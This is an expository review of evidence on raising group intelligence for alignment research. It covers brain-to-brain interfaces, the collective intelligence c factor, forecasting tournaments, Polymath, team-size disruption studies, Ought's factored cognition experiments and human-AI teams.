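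Implants have let a paralysed man use another person's hand. Keith Thomas lost movement from the chest down in a diving accident in 2020, according to National Geographic's *He Lost His Sense of Touch in a Spinal Cord Injury* (2026). In *Cortically Interfaced Human Avatar Enables Remote Volitional Grasp and Shared Discriminative Touch*, a 2025 preprint, a computer decodes the movement he intends and stimulates another person's arm muscles so that their hand closes around an object. Pulses in the touch area of his cortex give him a sense of how firm the object is. Blindfolded, he could tell objects apart by firmness 64% of the time. A second partner had limited use of their own arm, and the researchers stimulated that partner's spinal cord as well as the muscles. Together, Thomas and this partner poured from a bottle successfully in 94% of attempts.

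The system reads and stimulates only Thomas's brain, so it isn't a brain-to-brain interface. But he has implants for both reading and stimulating, and a richer link between two people would need both at each end, so the other person would also have to accept brain surgery.

*Listening to speech with a guinea pig-to-human brain-to-brain interface* (2021) describes sending speech, a richer signal than a flash, through a guinea pig's brain to human listeners. The guinea pig only relayed the speech, which came from a person and meant nothing to the animal.

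### Using EEG to decide whose vote counts more

Software can also combine recordings from several brains without stimulating any of them. The people don't have to meet. Jiang and colleagues mention an early system that pooled the brain activity of people who had done the same task on different days.

The idea rests on a known weakness of majority voting. Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question independently, one with a 90% chance of being right and the others with 60% each. A majority vote will be right 79% of the time, which is worse than asking the first person alone. The best rule weights each vote by log[p/(1 − p)], where p is that person's chance of being right. Here the first person's vote outweighs the other two together, so the group is right 90% of the time. But p is hard to find for each person on each question. People can state how confident they are, but their estimates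 are often wrong.

In *Group augmentation in realistic visual-search decisions via a hybrid brain-computer interface* (2017), Valeriani, Cinel and Poli had people look for a target in briefly shown pictures. Software used each person's EEG and response time to estimate how likely their answer was to be correct, and weighted their vote accordingly. Groups using this method made better decisions than groups that used a simple majority or weighted votes by stated confidence. When members could communicate through the computer, they made more errors individually, and their stated confidence no longer indicated who was right.

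Of all the work with several people's brains, this comes closest to improving a group's judgement. Part of the gain comes from response times, which a keyboard can measure without EEG, so the brain recording adds less than the total gain. The method also has to be trained on many past decisions whose correct answers are known, which are easy to collect when the question is whether a picture contained a target. Alignment researchers who disagree about whether a training method will control a superintelligence have no settled cases to train it on, and they form their opinions over months rather than in a second.

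### Does synchrony show that linked brains would work better?

When people do something together, their brain activity tends to rise and fall together. *NeuResonance* (2025), which explores ways to increase this synchrony with shared sounds, images and touch, cites studies of pairs watching a film, solving a puzzle or playing an online game. Stronger synchrony is associated with closeness, cooperation and, in some studies, better team performance. These associations don't show that increasing synchrony through a direct link between brains would make people a better team.

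Two people who look at the same thing will have similar brain activity even if neither affects the other. If they pay closer attention, their activity will be more alike and they will probably do better at the task, so synchrony will predict success without causing it. For example, the four rats at Duke learned to synchronise their neurons in a task where the researchers passed no signals between their brains, but gave them all a pulse at the same moment and rewarded them for firing together. In the Duke monkeys, correlated activity predicted success even before the target had appeared. Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute this to attention, because the only thing the monkeys had in common at that point was the arm on their screens.

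The researchers also tested whether shared surroundings explained all of the coordination. They compared each monkey's movement with its partner's from a different attempt at the same target. If the monkeys were only reacting to the same picture, these mismatched pairs should be as similar as the real ones. With joysticks, the real pairs were more similar in only 3 of 13 sessions. When the monkeys moved the arm with their brain activity, the real pairs were more similar in every session. So there was some coordination beyond reacting to the same picture, but each monkey could see the arm its partner was helping to move and could adjust to the partner that way.

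To show that synchrony itself helps, researchers have to change it and measure the effect. In *Dual brain stimulation enhances interpersonal learning through spontaneous movement synchrony* (2021), Pan and colleagues passed weak alternating currents through the scalps of a teacher and a pupil who was learning a song. Pupils learned better when the two currents rose and fell together than when they were opposed, which is much stronger evidence than a correlation. But the pairs also began to move in time with each other, which seems to account for part of the benefit. The equipment passed no information from one brain to the other, so the study supports giving two people the same rhythm but provides little evidence about connecting their brains.

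Synchrony may also be the wrong goal for researchers. Colleagues who think alike tend to miss the same mistakes, so a second opinion is most useful when it is independent of the first.

### Has anyone sent an idea?

No published experiment has sent a concept, a mental model or a step of a proof directly from one human brain to another. Bentley (2026) writes in *Can your brain talk to others while asleep?* that computers can roughly work out what someone is imagining, but that we have no way to transfer it into another brain. The words sent in Grau's experiment come closest, but they arrived as flashes whose meaning the receiver had to look up.

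A code can carry any idea if people have enough time. A 100-character line of a proof would take about five and a half hours to send at BrainNet's 0.30 bits a minute, assuming one bit per character. The receiver would then have a line of text to read, as with an email. Rao and colleagues hope instead to pass on what people can't express, but there is no agreed code for that.

As future work, Jiang and colleagues suggest reading brain activity with functional MRI and stimulating areas beyond the visual cortex to deliver "semantic concepts". Bostrom's objection that each brain stores concepts in its own way would apply here. Existing experiments have mostly avoided this problem by using signals that produce the same effect in everyone, such as a flash or a twitch.

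However, these experiments are weak evidence against a much larger link. TsviBT guesses that connecting two people usefully might take around 10,000 connections, and the experiments between people delivered their signals through a single magnetic coil. They could not have transferred an abstract idea even if brains were well suited to it. A better test would start with animals. Researchers could teach one animal a rule, link it to a second, and see whether the second could apply the rule to cases new to both. For comparison, they would also need a third animal that had only watched the first. A test in people would compare the link with an hour's conversation.

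## Laboratory studies of whether groups have an intelligence of their own

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. Psychologists explain this with a general ability called g, which they measure with IQ tests. In 2010, Anita Woolley of Carnegie Mellon University and her colleagues reported that groups that did well on one task also tended to do well on others, and that the members' IQs explained little of this. Woolley's team called the underlying ability collective intelligence, and the statistical factor that measures it is now called the c factor.

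If groups have a collective intelligence, called the c factor, that is distinct from their members' IQ, a team of alignment researchers could get better at thinking without any member becoming smarter or needing surgery. Some psychologists doubt that the c factor exists or think it only reflects the members' IQ.

### How factor analysis finds a hidden ability

Nobody can observe a c factor directly. Researchers infer it from the correlations between groups' scores on different tasks, where 1 means that two scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means that they are unrelated. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, gave 40 groups five tasks. These are the correlations between four of them:

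| | Pattern puzzles | Planning a shopping trip | Typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a shopping trip | 0.38 | | |
| Typing | 0.50 | 0.43 | |
| Moral judgement | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Suppose that a single ability, c, affects every task, and that the tasks have nothing else in common. Call the correlation between a task and c that task's loading. The correlation between any two tasks is then the product of their loadings, so we can work backwards. For the pattern puzzles,

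loading² = (0.38 × 0.50) / 0.43 ≈ 0.44,

which makes the loading about 0.66. The same method gives 0.57 for the shopping trip and 0.75 for typing.

This doesn't test anything yet, because some set of three loadings will fit almost any three positive correlations. The moral judgement task provides a test, because if one ability lies behind all four tasks, that task's loading should be the same whichever of the other three it is calculated from. The results nearly agree: 0.41 (0.27/0.66) from the puzzles, 0.32 from the shopping trip and 0.33 from typing. The agreement is partly luck, since with only 40 groups each correlation could easily be off by 0.2.

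Software does this for all the tasks at once and calculates how much of the variation in scores the strongest factor accounts for. Here that factor accounted for 43%, and the next for 18%. Woolley and colleagues point out that the first factor in IQ tests usually accounts for 30 to 50%.

The 43% sounds more impressive than it is. If every pair of k tasks has the same correlation r, the first factor accounts for

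[1 + (k − 1)r] / k

of the variation. The average correlation between the five tasks was 0.28, which gives 42%. Twenty tasks with the same correlations would give only 32%, and five completely unrelated tasks would give 20%. A correlation of 0.28 also means that a group's score on one task accounts for only about 8% of the variation in its score on another.

We also can't tell from factor analysis what the factor is. Anything that helps a group on every task will produce one, such as hard work or a single very able member.

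### What Woolley's groups did

The 40 groups in the first study had three members each and worked together for up to five hours. Each member first took an IQ test alone. At the end, each group played draughts against a computer to test whether c predicted performance on a new task. The correlation with the draughts result was 0.52 for c, 0.18 for the members' average IQ and 0.13 for the highest individual IQ in the group.

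The second study had 152 groups of two to five people, and its final task was an architectural design problem modelled on research and development work. The first factor accounted for 44% of the variation, and c again predicted performance on the final task better than IQ did. The researchers also gave the design problem to 63 people working alone. Individuals' IQ correlated with their results at 0.33, while groups' average IQ correlated with theirs at 0.18. Only the first correlation was statistically significant, but both are too imprecise for us to conclude that IQ matters less in groups.

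Woolley and colleagues then looked for what high-c groups had in common and found three things that predicted c. The first was social perceptiveness, which they measured with a test called Reading the Mind in the Eyes. People see photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. A group's average score had a correlation of 0.26 with c. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking had lower c (−0.41). Groups with more women had higher c (0.23), largely because women scored better on the eyes test. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c.

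Across both studies, the correlation between c and IQ was 0.15 for the average member and 0.19 for the most intelligent. Social perceptiveness was therefore more strongly correlated with c than IQ was, but not by much, and each of these correlations is uncertain by at least 0.14 in either direction. The correlation for turn-taking is larger, but it comes only from the groups that wore badges to record who was speaking. Even turn-taking may also be partly a result of a group's ability rather than a cause of it, since people speak more evenly when everyone has something useful to contribute.

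### Smart groups, or groups of smart people?

Bates and Gupta (2017) repeated the work with three samples of 26, 40 and 40 groups and reached almost the opposite conclusion. According to *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), Bates and Gupta found that members' average IQ accounted for over 80% of the differences between groups, and they could not distinguish its effect from 100%. Woolley's correlation of 0.15 corresponds to about 2% of the differences. In Bates and Gupta's data, social perceptiveness had only a modest effect on one task.

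Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, tested 85 Australian students in 29 groups and agreed with neither side. They found two factors, one for solving unfamiliar problems and one for knowledge such as vocabulary. These match an old theory of individual intelligence, so they may simply reflect the members' own abilities. Their two-factor model fitted better than the alternatives but poorly by the usual standards, and 29 groups is very few for choosing between models.

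The 2024 study also found no significant link between group scores and social perceptiveness or turn-taking. The correlation with social perceptiveness was 0.27, almost exactly what Woolley had found, and it missed significance only because the sample was so small. The turn-taking result, however, conflicts with Woolley's. Groups with less equal conversation did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.19, and Woolley's result falls outside the margin of error.

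Across the study's 29 groups, members' average IQ had a correlation of 0.69 with the group's score on pattern puzzles, but only 0.24 with its total score on all five tasks. The test that members took individually had also included pattern puzzles. IQ can therefore look very important or fairly unimportant in the same groups, depending on which group score a researcher uses.

### Pooling the studies

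Most of these studies are small, but *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a c factor. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27 and the factor accounted for 44% of the variation, nearly the same as in the 2010 study. How a group collaborated predicted c best, followed by its members' skill and then its composition.

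Woolley co-wrote that paper, and all 22 studies came from the team's own research programme. The 2021 review by Rowe and colleagues also includes other researchers' work and covers 19 samples and 1,359 groups. Woolley and her collaborators had reproduced the c factor in every attempt, but all the independent attempts had failed at least in part.

This pattern should worry anyone who wants to use the c factor, but one fairly innocent explanation is that Woolley's collaborators mostly used similar tasks, while the independent teams often changed them. The c factor may be real for one set of tasks and disappear on others, which would make it less general than its name suggests. The best way to find out would be a joint study in which both sides agree on the tasks and the analysis in advance.

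Rowe and colleagues also asked how well c predicts a group's performance on a task outside the original set. The average correlation over eight samples and 857 groups was 0.26, about half what Woolley found with draughts. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.40.

With a correlation of 0.26, we would expect a group one standard deviation above average on c to reach the 60th percentile on a new task. An AI lab that tested ten teams and kept the best could expect that team to reach about the 66th percentile. That gain is worthwhile if the test takes an afternoon, but it is tiny compared with TsviBT's target.

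In the same review, members' average IQ predicted group performance even less well, with a correlation of 0.06, but only five samples, with 366 groups, had measured it. Three older meta-analyses of group performance found an average correlation of 0.28, which is about the same as c's. Because so few studies measured both c and IQ, we don't know how much c would add for a manager who already knew the members' IQs.

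Graf, Gimpel and Barlow, in *Clarifying the Structure of Collective Intelligence in Teams*, pooled data from 745 teams, including Woolley's from 2010, and found no c factor. They sorted the tasks into types, such as generating ideas and resolving conflicts, and the estimated correlations between pairs of types averaged 0.001.

That is hard to reconcile with the raw data. Rowe and colleagues counted 171 correlations between tasks in 12 samples, many of them from the same papers, and 163 were positive. Graf and colleagues adjusted their estimates for whether teams met in person or online, which may have lowered the correlations. Their results were also initial. The 2024 paper by Rowe and colleagues describes a later version, in which the c factor held for well-structured tasks such as logical puzzles but not for ill-structured ones that involve planning, creativity or conflicting aims. If that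 is right, the c factor may not hold for alignment research, which is very ill-structured.

*The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025), the latest analysis, keeps the general factor but finds three narrower ones beneath it: collective memory, attention and reasoning. Collective memory includes knowing who in the group knows what. The three-part model fits especially well in established groups, which have had time to learn this. The paper has the same number of studies, people and groups as Riedl's earlier analysis, so it almost certainly reanalyses the same data and should not count as further evidence that c exists.

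### Why the same field gives such different answers

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. Woolley's team has groups type text into a shared document, solve sudokus, unscramble words and memorise pictures. In the typing task, the score is the number of words typed, minus errors and skipped words, so a group does well by dividing up the text sensibly. Typing was also one of the tasks most closely related to c in the 2010 study. Bates and Gupta used more tasks from conventional IQ tests, where one person who sees the answer can often solve the problem for the group. Unsurprisingly, organisation matters more in the first kind of task and ability in the second. Research needs both organisation and ability, and nobody has shown which set of tasks resembles it more.

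The way people communicate may matter as well. In LSE's *Do groups of smart people perform better than groups of less intelligent people?*, Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis describe groups that worked by text chat. Those that did well on one task were no more likely to do well on another, and groups of more intelligent people did no better than the rest. But in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, Engel, Woolley and colleagues (2014) found that social perceptiveness predicted c equally well online and face to face. The two teams used different tasks, so text chat can't fully explain why their results differed.

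Another reason is that IQ can't explain much in a study where everyone has a similar IQ. Suppose its correlation with group performance is 0.50 in the general population. Among groups whose IQs vary only half as much, the correlation drops to about 0.28. Many participants were university students, and random grouping narrows the range further, because the average IQ of three random people varies only 58% as much as the IQ of one. But this is probably only part of the explanation, because group averages on the 18-question IQ test in Woolley's first study ranged quite widely, from 4 correct answers to nearly 13.

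For alignment research, the narrow range of ability may be the right one to study. Members of teams at an AI lab have already passed a demanding selection process, so differences in how they work together could explain more of the differences in their results than they would in the general population. That wouldn't mean ability doesn't matter, since the lab selected for it.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021) reports that collaboration was about twice as important as members' skill in Riedl's data. This is a hopeful finding, because it is easier to change how people work together than how clever they are. But a measure of collaboration taken while a group works on its tasks can partly reflect how well the group is doing, which gives it an unfair advantage over a test that members took alone. A group that is stuck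 on a sudoku will probably look badly coordinated, even if the real problem is that none of its members can solve sudokus.

### An experiment that chose the members

The best way round this problem is to control who goes into each group and measure the effect. Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Effects of Group Composition and Dynamics on Collective Performance*. They recruited participants online and preregistered their main analysis. The task was to assign students to rooms that each student valued differently, under restrictions such as two students who could not be neighbours. Everyone first did the task alone and took the eyes test. The researchers then formed 196 groups of three with different mixtures of skill and social perceptiveness, and gave each group five new versions of the task.

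Groups whose average skill was one standard deviation higher scored about 0.40 standard deviations higher. The same difference in social perceptiveness added 0.13. Skill was nearly 12 times as important as social perceptiveness for predicting how an unfamiliar group would do. Groups whose members took turns making moves finished faster and groups that chatted more took longer, but neither scored higher.

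This is strong evidence that social perceptiveness helps a little and skill helps a lot, at least on this task. The design favours skill because the researchers measured it on the same task the groups would do. It also can't show whether a c factor exists, because that would require several different kinds of task. But an alignment team is in a similar position. It usually hires people for one kind of work and can look at what they have done before, so it should probably put most of its effort into finding people who are good at that work.

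Even in a simple online task, the best statistical model, which used 19 facts about the group members, explained only 45% of the variation in groups' scores.

### Does a high-c group think better than its members?

The c factor compares groups with other groups, so a group could have the highest c in a study and still do worse than its best member would have done alone. Even if the c factor is real, it doesn't show that organising people produces thinking that no individual could manage.

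A study with no conversation gives better evidence for that. Kosinski and colleagues (2012), whose work Rowe and colleagues summarise, gave people an IQ test of pattern puzzles with eight possible answers each. They then combined people's answers into imaginary groups and scored each group's most popular answer to each puzzle. Individuals had an average IQ of 122, and groups of 12 scored the equivalent of 145.

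A gain of 23 points is larger than any in the brain stimulation experiments. The method works because people who know the answer choose the same option, while those who are guessing spread their choices over many. Suppose each person has a 40% chance of getting a question right, and the wrong answers are spread evenly over the other seven options. Of 12 people, about five will choose the right answer and about one will choose each wrong one.

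Voting needs a list of possible answers and more people who favour the right answer than any wrong one. If alignment is beyond everyone alive, as Yudkowsky and TsviBT think, the right answer may get no votes. Voting also fails when people make the same mistake, which is likely in a small field whose members read the same papers.

### Strangers for an afternoon, colleagues for years

Nearly all these groups were made up of strangers or slight acquaintances who worked together for a few hours on problems with a scoring key. An alignment team may spend two years on a question without knowing whether it has made progress.

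Some of the results may still apply to research teams that work together for years. A few people dominating a discussion could do even more damage over two years than over an afternoon, if their colleagues stop bringing them objections. Social perceptiveness may help less over time, because strangers have to guess who is good at what, while colleagues have had time to find out. Research also depends heavily on specialised knowledge, which a group hardly needs for unscrambling words.

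The longest studies run for weeks or months. The Association for Psychological Science's *How to Become the Smartest Group in the Room* describes one that followed teams of management students for two months. Teams with higher c scored significantly better on their group tests, which suggests that c reflects more than a team's mood on the day of the test. Two months is still short for a research project, and exam questions, unlike research questions, have known answers.

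### Can anyone raise a group's c factor?

Woolley and colleagues suggested in 2010 that raising a group's intelligence should be much easier than raising a person's, perhaps with better tools for working together. To demonstrate this, researchers would need to measure c in many groups, give a random half of them some training or a new tool, and measure c again months later, using different tasks to rule out practice. None of the studies above did this, so they offer no evidence that a team can raise its c and keep the gain.

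The closest study is *Collective Attention and Collective Intelligence*, an experiment with 584 people in 146 teams. The researchers randomly gave each team a stable hierarchy, an unstable one or no specified hierarchy, and recorded how the members talked. Teams with a stable hierarchy spoke in a more cooperative and synchronised way, while members of the other teams interrupted each other more. But the effect of hierarchy on collective intelligence depended on the mix of men and women in the team, so a research lab couldn't assume that a stable hierarchy would make its own teams think better.

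## Field evidence from teams doing research and forecasting

A forecasting tournament that began in 2011 comes closer to real work than the laboratory studies of groups do. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored the tournament, in which five university groups competed to predict world events. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned volunteers to different ways of working. It could therefore test whether organising people differently improves their judgement, a question the c factor studies left open.

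### Training, teamwork and selection in a forecasting tournament

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on two years of forecasts on 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Forecasters gave a probability and could change it until the question closed, about 100 days later on average. Some worked alone, while others joined online teams of up to 25 people (15 in the second year), where they could share news and criticise each other's reasoning. Some people in each group also took a 45-minute lesson in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events happen, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

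The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. Someone who gave a 90% chance to an event that happened scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and someone who gave it 10% scores 1.62. Lower is better, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. These are the average scores from the second year, for questions that stayed open at least a month:

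| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no lesson | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, with lesson | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, no lesson | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, with lesson | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| In an elite team | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, the lesson alone reduced the score by 8%, teamwork alone by 18%, and the two together by 28%. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who always gave the actual outcome a 56% chance would score 0.39, and one who always gave it a 63% chance would score 0.28. The gain is real but modest, and some of the 18% may come from extra instruction that only team members received, on how to explain a forecast and criticise one constructively.

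After the first year, the researchers put the 60 best forecasters, about 2% of the total, in five teams of 12. These "superforecasters" had error scores about half those of untrained people working alone. We don't know how much the teams helped, because all 60 joined one and we can't see how well they would have done by themselves. They also made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, and it is easier to be right with more recent news. More frequent updating can't be the whole explanation, though, because they were already well ahead in the first week.

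People picked for one good year usually do worse the next, because some of them were lucky. The superforecasters didn't, and Mellers and colleagues take this as a sign that working together made them more skilful. That may be right, but being told they were the best could also have made them work harder. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* ranks past performance in the same field first among factors associated with good forecasting, and teamwork fourth, just ahead of intelligence.

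In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied 743 of the forecasters and found that they were already above average in intelligence and political knowledge. The tournament is therefore better evidence about what might help a researcher than most of the brain stimulation experiments.

The forecasting evidence is also relevant to what Yudkowsky and Soares want most, which is people who know when they are fooling themselves. A 45-minute lesson made forecasters less overconfident for the rest of a tournament year, and nobody has shown that an implant can do this. But trained forecasters were still somewhat overconfident. When people said soon after a question opened that an outcome was certain, they were right only about 70% of the time. Forecasters also got a score after each question, and alignment researchers rarely get that kind of feedback.

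The project improved its forecasts further by using software to combine them. The best method gave some forecasters more weight, discounted older forecasts, and then pushed the average towards 0% or 100%. The last step makes sense if people have different evidence. Suppose two people start at 50% and each moves to 70% because of something the other hasn't seen. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so both together give odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%. Averaging the two forecasts would give only 70%, the same as if there were one piece of evidence.

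### What Polymath solved, and where it stalled

In 2009 Timothy Gowers of Cambridge tried to get a crowd to solve a mathematical problem. This differs from forecasting because the participants have to find the answer themselves, not choose between outcomes that someone else has written down. The format, called Polymath, has many people post small contributions on a public blog, in place of a few people working in private.

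The first problem concerned noughts and crosses on a board with many dimensions. With enough dimensions, anyone who fills a fixed fraction of the squares, however small, must complete a line. Mathematicians had known this since 1991, but only through an indirect proof, and Gowers wanted an elementary one. He announced success after 37 days. Michael Nielsen, in *Reinventing Discovery* (2011), counts 27 contributors and about 800 mathematical comments. Most of the work came from a handful of them, including Gowers and Terence Tao, who had both already won Fields Medals.

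TsviBT objects that nobody can see a group's thinking well enough to copy it, so the record of the work may be as useful as the proof. According to Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL*, Gowers suggested that the record might be the first full account of how people solved a serious research problem, including the false starts and dead ends. Anyone who wants to study how good researchers correct each other can read it.

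Polymath's best-known project built on Yitang Zhang's 2013 proof that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70 million apart. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014) describes the effort to understand and improve this work. Within months the group had reduced the bound from 70 million to 4,680. Then James Maynard, working alone, found a different method that gave 600, and the group used it to reach 246. The group's large reductions depended on ideas from Zhang and Maynard.

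The same retrospective reports that several other Polymath projects started well and then stalled. The early ideas ran into obstacles, people drifted away, and too few remained to keep the discussion going. One of these groups worked on the Erdős discrepancy problem, a question about patterns in sequences of plus and minus ones. Tao solved it alone in 2015, using a simplification the group had found.

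A crowd also seems to be good at finding mistakes. When Vinay Deolalikar claimed a proof about P versus NP, a famous problem in computer science, mathematicians examined it online in the Polymath style and reached a strong consensus that the errors probably couldn't be fixed. This is encouraging for alignment researchers who worry about false solutions, but they often disagree about what would count as an error, whereas mathematicians all accept the rules a proof has to satisfy.

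### Do small teams make the breakthroughs?

Polymath provides only a handful of cases, all in mathematics. Researchers have studied more broadly what kind of team does original work, using records of who wrote which papers and who cited them.

Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. A version appeared in *Nature* in 2019. They used a measure called the disruption index, based on the idea that people who cite a truly new paper stop citing the work it replaced. The index is

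D = (F − B) / (F + B + R),

where F is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If six papers cite the new one alone, two cite it together with its references and 12 cite only the references, D is (6 − 2)/20 = 0.2. A score near 1 means that the paper displaced earlier work, and a score near −1 means that it developed earlier work.

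Larger teams had lower disruption scores. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the 5% most cited, but 72% more likely to write one among the 5% most disruptive. If team size caused this difference, a lab looking for a new approach to alignment should keep its teams very small.

The finding is heavily disputed. Larger teams cite more references, and a longer reference list gives later papers more chances to cite something on it, which lowers D regardless of what the paper contributed. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, find that the relation between D and team size is very small and turns positive at eight authors. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, ran the analysis in 60 ways they considered equally reasonable. Larger teams had significantly lower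 scores in 58 of them, but a team of seven scored on average only about 5% of a standard deviation below a team of two. The gap between a median author and one in the top tenth was six times as large.

In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026), Huang and Xie compare each paper with one of its references at a time and average the results, so a long reference list no longer lowers a paper's score. By this measure, disruption rises with team size, from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The measure also identifies Nobel Prize papers and other recognised breakthroughs much better than the old index does.

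Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, reply that almost every important paper counts as disruptive under the new measure. If a paper has N citations and one of its references has C, the score for that pair can't fall below 1 − 2C/N. A paper with 5,000 citations therefore scores at least 0.8 against any reference with 500 or fewer. This is a good objection, and it makes the measure's success with Nobel papers much less impressive, since nearly all of them are highly cited. Of 107 prize-winning papers classed as developing earlier work under the old index, 106 are classed as disruptive under the new one.

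The reply defends the original claim less successfully. Among papers with the same number of references, larger teams are more likely to produce work that strongly develops earlier ideas, but this doesn't show that they are less likely to produce disruptive work. Leibel and Bornmann's estimate seems the best guide for now, and the effect is so small that it gives a lab little reason to choose one team size over another.

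Distance may matter a little too. Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, found that 28% of papers from teams in one city had a positive disruption score, compared with 22% from teams whose members were more than 600 kilometres apart. Controlling for field, period, team size and individual authors shrank the difference to 20.4% against 19.5%. These results use the disputed index, but the paper also analysed statements about who did what on nearly 90,000 papers. The same scientist helped conceive the research 63% of the time when working in a local team and 51% of the time in a remote one.

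### Why publication records can't tell us what a team should look like

A team's size depends partly on the problem it works on. A particle physics experiment needs hundreds of people, while someone with a strange new idea may not be able to persuade one colleague to join. That alone could make small teams look more original.

Suppose that an exploratory project has a 10% chance of disrupting its field and a routine project has a 2% chance, whatever the size of the team. If half of small teams' projects are exploratory but only a tenth of large teams' are, 6% of small teams' projects will disrupt their fields, compared with 2.8% of large teams' projects. The difference comes entirely from the choice of projects, so splitting up a large team would not make its projects more likely to disrupt their field.

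Researchers try to correct for this by controlling for topic and comparing papers by the same scientist. In Wu and colleagues' data, nearly two thirds of the effect remained. But a scientist may write up a risky idea alone and join a large team for a safe one, and a database that records only the field and the words in the abstract won't show which idea was risky. The same problem affects the finding about remote teams. People often invite a distant colleague because they need a particular technique, and that colleague joins after someone else has had the idea.

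The effects of team size are also hard to separate from those of funding and institutions. Leibel and Bornmann point out that small teams might do more original work because they are more common in places that support risky research. Wu and colleagues found that small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones, which suggests that a team's circumstances matter at least as much as its size. To settle the question, a funder would have to give the same problems to teams of randomly chosen sizes and wait several years.

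### Splitting a question among people who can't see all of it

Ought, a non-profit research group, ran experiments on factored cognition with alignment in mind. Factored cognition means breaking a hard question into pieces small enough for someone to answer without knowing the whole question. Ought hoped to use this to supervise AI, with people or trusted systems checking one small step at a time. The idea also matters here because, if it worked for any problem, a large enough group of ordinary people could do the work of a genius.

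In an early relay test in late 2018, each programmer spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming puzzle, then handed their notes and code to someone new. The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and spent 48 hours on them, but solved only four. One person would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle, though the comparison isn't fair because the volunteers were inexperienced and spread over too many puzzles. Some spent their whole turn reading a ten-page document. The longest chain had 41 players and failed partly because of a mistake in one line of code that nobody could find in ten minutes. People made the most progress when the previous player had left a clear next step.

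Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains why the organization then switched from producing answers to checking them. Any interesting task needed an enormous number of subtasks, and it is often easier to check an answer than to find one, as with a sudoku. In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album but could read only 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, and one was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each pair of answers went to a new judge, who had to work out in the same way which answer was honest.

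These trees of questions grew too large as well. One involved 22 people and 195 pieces of work, ran for over two months and never reached an answer. Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people played, but most of the strategies they found only suited the rules of the game. It concluded that a few people would have to work full-time on developing better ones, and that it hadn't yet shown the method to be reliable.

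The last of these experiments was simpler. Ought (2020) had experts read a film review and make a clearly true or clearly false claim about it. They supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and another expert picked out quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the judges rejected any step, the whole claim counted as false.

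The judges got 34 of 49 claims right, or 69%, where guessing would give about half. But the researchers chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the results, and other reasonable rules gave 59% or 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended not to notice when evidence was missing. For example, one argument said that a critic was glad a film had reached audiences abroad, but never showed that the film's politics were the reason.

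Any member of the group could have read the whole review in five minutes and would have done better alone than the group did. Real research teams avoid this problem by letting everyone see the project. The experiments are therefore weak evidence against teamwork, but they do count against the hope that many people can replace one person who understands the whole problem. They don't show how well alignment work can be divided.

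Ought's experiments with people ended without a clear result. Wei Dai later commented on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) that the results did not seem very conclusive, and asked whether there would be more. Ought had used people partly because the AI systems of 2019 couldn't reason well enough to replace them. By 2022 it was using language models instead to split up reasoning tasks, and was building a research assistant called Elicit.

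### Teams of people and AI

Researchers working with an AI assistant are now more common than any kind of team Ought tried. The broadest review of such pairs is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which pools 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, human or AI, working alone.

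Combining a person with an AI helped when the person was better at the task, but made things worse when the AI was better, probably because people overruled it at the wrong moments. The combinations also did better at creating things than at making decisions, though few of the experiments involved creating anything. Most of the systems in the review are older than GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and many did one narrow job such as classifying images. The exact numbers are therefore weak evidence about current models, but the pattern is a reason to doubt that a person will remain useful in every pair as the AI improves.

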